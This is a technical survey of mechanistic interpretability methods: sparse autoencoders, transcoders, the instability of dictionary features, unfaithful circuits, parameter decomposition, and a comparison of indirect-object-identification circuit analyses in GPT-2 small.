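An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP block computes with it. The block is nonlinear, so the effect of one SAE feature on another across the block depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem because it learns to approximate the block's output from its input. If the researcher holds the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for a given prompt, each transcoder feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight to the input of a later feature. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable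 LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer l is therefore

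ŷ(l) = W(1→l)f(1) + W(2→l)f(2) + … + W(l→l)f(l),

where f(j) lists the activations of the features that read at layer j, and W(j→l) contains the directions they write at layer l. Researchers train all the layers together. The design suits concepts that several layers build up jointly, which separate transcoders would list again at every layer.

### Why a dictionary might find the model's concepts

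If a model does store concepts in superposition, there is a mathematical reason to expect a sparse dictionary to recover them. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem under which any two dictionaries that fit the data are the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem requires that the reconstruction is exact, that the data contain enough different combinations of features, and that different combinations of at most k features produce different activations. The pentagon meets the last requirement for k = 1 but not for k = 2, as the two descriptions above show.

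A test of the theorem used artificial data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. A TopK SAE with 16 features recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. When a TopK SAE had twice as many features as there were true directions, its features resembled the true ones (0.95), but separate training runs agreed less well (0.77). When it had a tenth as many, the two figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows the right number of features for a language model, and real reconstructions are never exact, so the theorem gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

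The practical argument is that people can read the circuits built from these features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model at Anthropic. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the circuit, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, which in turn activate features for saying "DAG". The researchers did not have to specify any of these steps in advance.

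The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. They then grouped related features by hand, which they say probably loses information. Since neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, the readability of the resulting graphs is now a more important argument for features than their size.

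### Larger dictionaries have different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and compared them using a method they call stitching.

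Stitching inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent ("latent" is their word for a feature). If reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates information already in the smaller SAE. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar features in the smaller SAE. To avoid testing every combination, they classified a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

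By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of these novel features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. Two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, showed the same division between novel features and the rest, although the best threshold was 0.4. A small dictionary therefore leaves out information that a larger one represents.

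A larger dictionary also uses different features to represent the information it shares with a smaller one. In feature splitting, narrower features replace a broad one. For example, a feature for base64 text split into features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII text. Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each color and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the combined features even if the model represents color and shape separately.

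To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their SAEs. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's entries, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The entries also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of 3,072.

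This is weaker evidence than the stitching experiments. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the listed parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Even a model that stored Einstein as a single concept might place that concept near "scientist" and "Germany". But the experiment shows that dictionary size can determine whether a researcher finds one Einstein feature or several broader ones.

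Ameisen and colleagues ran into a similar problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. A specific feature can also take over some of a general feature's role, which researchers call feature absorption. A feature for American cities might then be inactive on New York because New York has its own feature. Someone who ablated the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model handles New York by other means.

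### The same data with a different random seed

A dictionary can also change when its size stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each.

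In TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one, including some with clear meanings. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew or k increased, and rose with longer training.

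Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. (Gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.) Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ReLU SAEs more stable, but at a cost. They trained many SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred in other runs:

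| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Leask and colleagues' ReLU SAEs fit this pattern, since 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were among the most consistent, with an average similarity of 0.80. This average cannot be compared with the 42% above, which is the share of features that pass a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the most consistent settings for each SAE type, which may partly explain the different ranking. High agreement therefore seems possible for TopK SAEs, but researchers cannot assume it for a dictionary they have downloaded.

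Stable features, the ones that recur, also matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable features or four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. Automatically written explanations of the remaining features could still score well, so a plausible label is poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

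Unstable features are more than noise, because those from different runs lay in much the same subspace, which had fewer dimensions than the one spanned by the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each run described the plane with different directions. As with the rotated axes in the two-number network, researchers using different SAEs would agree on the plane but not on how to divide it into features.

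Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) instead used six statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable. Their predictor ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Contrary to their expectations, features with close neighbors in the dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones. Stability also depended heavily on the SAE's settings. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable with k = 64, but only 3% with k = 256, where most features were rarely or never active. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to differ, and reports a training method that raises agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

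### What the features fail to rebuild

Every dictionary leaves some error, and making the dictionary larger reduces it only slowly. Leask and colleagues' largest SAE had 128 times as many features as their smallest, but its squared error was still 42% as large. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. It left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A version with ten active features in every layer left about 5–12% unexplained in the first few layers, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

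These errors add up when a researcher replaces all the MLP blocks with the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of them.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the replacement model's errors back as constants, so that its activations and output exactly match the original model's. In the resulting graph, an error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace what caused it. In one case, Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find what caused the refusal.

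### The right output by a different route

Adding the errors back guarantees that the replacement matches the model's output on one prompt, but not that it computes that output the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, explains why this problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs an activation gives one valid description of its contents, even if an inconvenient one. A transcoder is meant to describe a computation, and different computations can produce the same outputs on the training data.

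Olah's example is a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned this solution. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it consisted of copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature that was active on p and output p. This is sparser because one feature replaces three, but the original network has no separate mechanism for p.

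The transcoder and the original network respond differently to inputs near p. Suppose the new feature writes p × ReLU(p·x − 2), which gives the right answer at p because p·p is 3. If the first input drops to 0.9, the original network's output starts (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as if the three inputs depended on one another. Olah could remove the false feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the network does. He calls the results preliminary and doubts that real transcoders should match these responses perfectly, since superposition blurs them.

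CLTs can also miss steps in a computation, because their early features can write directly to late layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer found both steps.

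The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it counts an active feature only once, however many layers the feature writes to. Some penalties also depend on the size of what a feature writes, but even then, writing equally to four layers only doubles the penalty, while using four separate features would quadruple it. One reader of the post objected that such a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the experiment did not test. The objection is fair if the goal is only to predict behavior, but the CLT's circuit is already wrong about where the model computes an intermediate step.

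The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. Zhuo and colleagues found a milder imbalance in Qwen. Their CLT used few features in the last layers and more than expected in the first, but the middle layers still had the most, so early features do not always take over the whole computation.

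The two kinds of transcoder can also support different explanations of the same behavior. Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT license with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Using separate transcoders, Lange and colleagues found features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked with features for "sell" and related words. They found no counterpart to the verb features in a CLT, whose circuit suggested pure memorization. When they suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and a similar change occurred on a license they made up. This supports the more general mechanism involving verb lists, although they acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the MIT license.

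Ameisen and colleagues had already noted the risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. They also compared how the original model and the error-corrected replacement model responded to the same changes. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so these circuits are more reliable over short stretches than long ones.

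### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. This pragmatic view is enough for many purposes. When Marks and colleagues ablated 55 features to make a classifier rely less on gender, the result did not depend on those features being the only possible ones. An intervention on the original model also remains valid wherever its direction came from, so if suppressing a direction changes "sell" to "selling", that is a fact about the model.

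Anyone who makes this reply gives up the stronger claim that the feature is one of the model's own parts. One researcher may attribute an answer to an Einstein feature, while another, using a smaller dictionary, may attribute it to features for scientists and Germany. Both explanations could pass a patching test, so passing doesn't show how many parts the model uses. Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, as the missing verb features suggest.

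Song and colleagues argue that claims about causes or safety need features that demonstrably recur across runs. Repeating an analysis with another seed and another dictionary size would filter out many accidental features. It would not reliably catch the errors described by Olah and by Lange and colleagues, because the sparsity penalty encourages the same shortcut in every run. To detect those errors, researchers have to intervene on the original model at the step in question, for example by blocking what the first layer passes to the second.

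## Choosing the unit by the question, and looking for units in the weights

SAE features can be useful without being the model's own parts, and the same could be true of heads and neurons. Some researchers therefore choose a unit for each question instead of looking for one that is right in general. Others think activations are the wrong place to look for the model's parts, and look in its weights instead.

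### Matching the unit to the goal

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues treat every unit as a causal mediator, an intermediate step through which the input affects the output. They call the effect of patching a unit its indirect effect. Since this definition fits a layer as well as a direction, researchers need other grounds for choosing between them. Mueller and colleagues compare units by how finely they divide the model and how easily researchers can search through them:

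| Unit | Number of candidates | How to search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers and blocks | Dozens | Test each one | They carry many kinds of information, so interventions have side effects |
| Attention heads | Hundreds or thousands | Test each one | Most have several roles, and others may compensate for a missing head |
| Neurons | Hundreds of thousands | Test each one, or estimate effects from gradients | Many are polysemantic, and there are too many groups to test |
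| Subspaces | Infinitely many | Optimize for a variable chosen in advance | The researcher needs a hypothesis and suitable data |
| Learned features | Infinitely many directions, reduced to a finite list by a dictionary | Train the dictionary, then test its entries | Reconstruction is imperfect, and someone has to label the features |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that activation patching can also hide interactions between components because it credits each one separately.

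Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for a good unit. An explanation built from it should use as little of the model as possible (sparsity), cover a wide range of inputs (generality), account for little besides the behavior being studied (selectivity), and match what the original model does (faithfulness). These criteria can conflict. For example, treating the whole model as one unit is perfectly faithful but explains nothing.

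Suppose a developer wants to stop GPT-2 small from copying digits. The edit has to work on new text and leave other abilities intact, but nobody needs to understand the unit. Head 10.2 is easy to find by testing every head, but it has other roles, so editing it is not selective enough. A direction within the head's output might be more selective but would be harder to find. The developer would still have to test the edit itself, since Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the places patching identifies as important are not always the best places to edit.

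A researcher who wants to explain how the model copies digits also needs units that people can understand, which is the hardest criterion to measure. For this goal, Mueller and colleagues suggest starting with SAE features if the researcher has plenty of compute and no strong hypothesis. If the researcher has a strong hypothesis, they suggest distributed alignment search (DAS), although the hypothesis may be wrong. For example, in a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces, but later work found that the model distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

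The advice about neurons needs updating because Mueller and colleagues support it partly with the comparison by Marks and colleagues, which did not test neurons in the stricter sense. The criteria do not depend on that comparison, and a researcher could apply them to the neurons that Arora and colleagues tested.

### What a finding in one unit supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should also match their conclusions to their evidence. Their argument has four steps:

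1. A statement such as "this feature controls refusal" is about causes. The researcher should specify the quantity that would settle it, called the estimand.
2. The estimand belongs to one of three levels. The researcher may be asking whether an activation predicts refusal (association), whether changing it makes refusals more or less frequent (intervention), or whether the model would have refused one particular prompt if the activation had been different (counterfactual). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.
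3. Even evidence at the right level usually fits several explanations. Those that the available tests cannot tell apart form an equivalence class.
4. The researcher can therefore claim only what all the explanations in the class have in common.

In the two-number network described earlier, for example, the class contains every pair of perpendicular axes, and the only result that is the same for every pair is the effect of patching the whole state.

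How far a researcher must narrow the class depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require only the right subspace, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements within it. The unstable SAE features that Gerasimov and colleagues found might therefore be good enough for steering, since they lay in much the same subspace across runs.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their methods support. This figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear language than of wrong results.

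Some researchers would reply that if an intervention works on a well-chosen test task, it may not matter which explanation is correct. Joshi and colleagues answer that explanations that agree on the test task can disagree on new inputs. They point to probes built on SAE features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a similar argument from the history of neuroscience. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because any result depends partly on how researchers measured it. A researcher who finds an important neuron should check whether the surrounding population carries the same information, and one who finds a population pattern should check whether a few neurons are enough. The researcher should then show that the model uses the information,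 and work out what operation each part performs and how the operations depend on one another. The last step is to check what stays the same in other conditions, such as a different random seed, and reconsider the original unit.

An experiment on mice shows why the dependencies matter. Before a planned movement, neurons in both hemispheres show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, neither recovered before the movement was due. Evidently, either hemisphere could restore the other. If the researchers had silenced only one, they might have concluded that it was unimportant, just as researchers who ablate a single attention head can underestimate its importance when it has a backup.

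### Whether localization becomes a convention

If the unit depends on the researcher's goal, and several explanations fit the same evidence, localization can seem to be a matter of convention. Joshi and colleagues reply with an analogy from geometry. A point has different Cartesian and polar coordinates, and neither set is the true one, but the distance between two points is the same in both systems. In their view, researchers discover the relations that stay the same across descriptions, and choose coordinates for convenience.

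The effect of intervening on a unit is also a fact about the model, whatever the reason for choosing that unit. Some units are less a matter of convention than others, since the architecture singles out an MLP block's neurons but not the residual stream's coordinates.

This reply is limited because what all the descriptions have in common depends on which descriptions are allowed. Allowing the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied would leave nothing to discover about how the network works. So the objection applies until researchers justify restricting which descriptions they allow. For linear maps, they can appeal to how blocks read the residual stream, but the case for sparse dictionaries depends more on the superposition hypothesis.

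### Splitting the weights into parts

A model's activations change with every prompt, but its weights stay the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at Goodfire, divides each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part measures its input's component along the direction v and writes that amount along the direction u. The parts and a remainder Δ, which training keeps small, add up exactly to the original matrix. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

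The aim is for the model to need only a few parts on any given input. A separate network estimates each part's importance g at each token position, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). The language model then runs with the altered matrix

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each m can take any value from that part's g to 1. An essential part therefore stays fully on, while an unneeded one may be on, off or anything in between. Training lowers the importance values while keeping the predictions close to those of the original model. It sets some of the m's at random and chooses others by a gradient search for the most damaging combination. A further penalty on frequent use discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs.

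The Goodfire researchers expect this to prevent feature splitting, because the predictions must stay accurate under every combination of unneeded parts, not only with all of them off. Suppose a matrix passes two-dimensional inputs on unchanged, and the training data contain three inputs of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. Two parts, one for each coordinate, are enough to do this. But three narrow parts would be sparser, because each could reproduce one of the inputs by itself. For the input (1, 0), the first narrow part gives the correct output while the others are off. If the second is also on, it adds (0.25, −0.43), and the output becomes (1.25, −0.43), which has the wrong length and direction. With the two coordinate parts, the unneeded one outputs zero for this input, so switching it on changes nothing.

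They tested the method on a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were ever used, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. When they repeated this with between half and four times as many available parts, the number used hardly changed, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries used more features. This supports the claim about feature splitting, although a stable number of parts does not show that different runs find the same ones.

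The method treats attention and MLP blocks alike because both consist largely of weight matrices. A part of the query matrix can also extend over all the heads in a layer, so the researcher does not have to assume that each head is a unit. In the model's second layer, one query part is active on forms of "to be", while one key part is active on words that often come before them, such as "there" in "there is". Apart from the encoding of position, head h's attention score for a query input x and a key input y is the sum, over all pairs of query and key parts, of

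(v_Q · x)(u_Q,h · u_K,h)(v_K · y),

where u_Q,h and u_K,h are the pieces of the two parts that belong to head h. The middle factor therefore shows how strongly each head connects a given pair. This layer has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, which makes 720 possible pairs.

The decomposition is still far from exact when the unneeded parts are off. The original model's loss was 2.71, and keeping only the parts with an importance above 0 raised it to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of parts also changes the model's predictions substantially. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 160-step search gave 25.3. The Goodfire researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable. Even so, these figures make it hard to regard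 the parts as the model's true mechanisms.

Parameter decomposition balanced sparsity and accuracy no better than transcoders when both were trained on the same objectives, although it had initially appeared to do better. It did transfer better to objectives it had not been trained on. In an automated test, its parts were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way. The main reasons to prefer it are its direct link to the weights and its treatment of attention.

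### Connections that serve no purpose

Reading a circuit from the weights also requires knowing how its parts affect one another. A virtual weight measures the direct connection between two units, usually as the dot product of the direction one unit writes to the residual stream and the direction the other reads from it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic study, shows why virtual weights can be misleading.

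The study uses a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to the logit of a possible next token. All of them pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream, and only about 2.1 million parameters determine them. Training therefore cannot set each connection independently, and some connections, called interference weights, end up with values that are useless or harmful.

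For example, after "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct connection from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this connection has on the predictions makes them worse, but the effect is small because other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely.

Turner and colleagues measured a connection's "effectiveness" by estimating how much removing it would change the predictions:

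effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a),

where a lists the connection's contributions to the logits and the variance weights each token by its predicted probability p. Suppose a connection adds 1 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.125. If its probability is 0.0001, the result is only about 0.00005, although the connection is just as strong. They also measured "helpfulness", which is how much the loss rises when the connection is removed. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but at moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together.

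To include attention and MLP features, Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, but the remaining 30% is still almost 100 million connections, far more than the original model has parameters. They suspect the problem is the choice of basis, since a model can have dense connections in one basis and sparse ones in another. They expect parameter decomposition to produce similar interference, because its parts also interact through the residual stream. Finding better parts within each matrix may therefore not be enough to make the whole circuit readable.

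### Units that combine a word with its role

Another proposal concerns information that depends on how concepts are arranged. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by simply adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models combine each word (a filler) with its position in the structure (a role). In their account, the representation is

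W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where f ⊗ r is a table containing every product of an entry of the filler vector f and an entry of the role vector r. The matrix W and the constant b turn the sum of these tables into an activation vector.

They found that representations of this form could closely approximate those in seven language models. They could also edit "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, after which the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever. A separate direction for every combination of word and role could produce the same sum, but 10,000 words and ten roles would require 100,000 directions, whereas the product form needs only 10,010 vectors. The product form also worked for combinations absent from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which is hard to explain if the model stores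 every combination separately. A dictionary that listed "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated features could still describe the activation accurately, but it would leave out the rule that connects them.

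## Heads and features compared on one task: indirect object identification

Few behaviors have as many independent analyses as indirect object identification (IOI), the task behind the Mary-and-John sentences. Researchers have traced it in the same model, GPT-2 small, using heads, learned features and directions, so their conclusions can be compared claim by claim.

An IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of them, and the model should continue with the other. The names can come in either order:

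- Answer first: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Answer second: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary" both times. Papers call the two orders ABBA and BABA, after the pattern of names in the completed sentence.

### The circuit of attention heads

Wang and colleagues published the first detailed account in 2022. They proposed that GPT-2 small finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They used path patching to work backwards from the output, identifying first the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They took the patches from prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

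Their 26 heads fall into seven classes. The table describes them for the answer-first prompt (the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John").

| Class | Active at | Mainly attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Record that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before |
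| Induction heads | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Send the same signal by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The final "to" | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
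| Backup name mover heads (eight heads) | The final "to" | Varies from head to head | Replace the name movers after an ablation |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles outside the original sentences. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's value and output matrices. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted from the circuit that, if the model discards repeated names, repeating the answer should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This result does not depend on the choice of unit, since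 it concerns only the model's input and output.

The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact, but these heads are not the whole mechanism. The model could not do the task with all the MLP blocks ablated, although ablating any one block after the first did little harm. The researchers also searched for sets of circuit heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The worst sets produced a gap of 3.09 points, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56, so the full model can do much of the task in ways that the circuit does not include.

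The choice of metric also limits what any unit can reveal. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on 99.3% of prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it requires the right name to beat every token in the vocabulary. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, point out that the model has to work out both that a name comes next and which name it is. The logit difference between the two names measures only the choice of name, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, whether the analysis uses heads, neurons or features.

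### The unexplained position signal

To steer attention away from "John", the S-inhibition heads must carry information about which name to avoid. Wang and colleagues found two such signals, a token signal that identifies the name and a position signal that identifies where it first appeared. The researchers separated the two with prompts in which one signal was correct and the other pointed to the wrong name. Both signals had an effect, but the position signal's effect was larger.

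The position signal came from the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. It fell less than 8% as much when the outputs came from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared rather than which name it is.

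They did not work out how the heads represent where the first mention is. The heads could encode its absolute position in the sentence, its distance from the second mention, or its order among the names. Patching whole heads can distinguish these possibilities only if the researcher already has a hypothesis to build the prompts around.

### Two name orders, partly different features

In 2024, Ge, Zhu and colleagues traced the task with SAE features for the attention blocks and transcoder features for the MLP blocks (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*). They worked backwards from the answer's logit, dropping features that contributed too little before tracing what had caused the rest. They then traced the important attention weights the same way, to pairs of features in the queries and keys.

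The features led back mostly to heads that were already known. Features that copy the answer came through heads 9.6 and 9.9, both name movers, and others came through previous token and induction heads. Ge and colleagues list three S-inhibition heads, of which 7.3 and 8.10 were on the 2022 list and 7.6 was not.

The features differed between the two name orders. In the answer-second prompt, "Mary" follows "and", which activates a feature for the second member of a pair. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which in this order is "and". A feature at the second "John" encodes that "and" came after the first. At the final "to", another feature uses this information to direct attention to the second member of the pair, and the name movers copy "Mary".

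In the answer-first prompt, the token after the first "John" is "went". Features at "went" indicate that a pair joined by "and" has just ended, and the induction heads copy this information to the second "John". The final "to" then attends to "Mary" based on a feature there that marks the first important person or object in a text. The heads play similar roles in both cases but identify the answer by different properties.

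Ge and colleagues overstate the difference when they say the two circuits consist of "completely different SAE features". Their detailed lists include features that play the same role in both circuits, such as those for the words "John" and "and". The circuits differ in the later features that connect the repeated name to the answer. Ge and colleagues also compared only one prompt in each order, and they call their interpretation non-rigorous. The comparison still suggests a distinction missing from the head-level account, and it suggests what the position signal might contain.

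### Testing the role of "and" without features

Kissane and colleagues reached a similar idea in the same year with different SAEs. They decomposed the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction heads, into features and an error term, then ablated the features one at a time. Three of these ablations noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three features seemed to be active on repeated names that had earlier come just before or just after "and". This suggested that the position signal indicates which side of "and" the repeated name was on, rather than a place in the sentence or a distance.

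They then tested this hypothesis without using the SAEs. At the second mention of the repeated name, they patched in the complete attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 from altered prompts. On their scale, 0% is the logit difference when these outputs are set to zero, and 100% is the logit difference in the intact model.

In the first test, they replaced all the names and added text at the start of the prompt and between the two mentions of the repeated name. These changes disrupted the token signal, the absolute positions and the distance, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The patched model retained 93% of the logit difference. In the second test, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the patched model retained 43%.

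The first test rules out absolute position and distance as important parts of the signal, but it cannot separate "the name after 'and'" from "the second name in the sentence", since both stayed the same. The second test separates them by changing "and" to "alongside", which keeps the names in the same order. The large drop shows that order alone is not enough.

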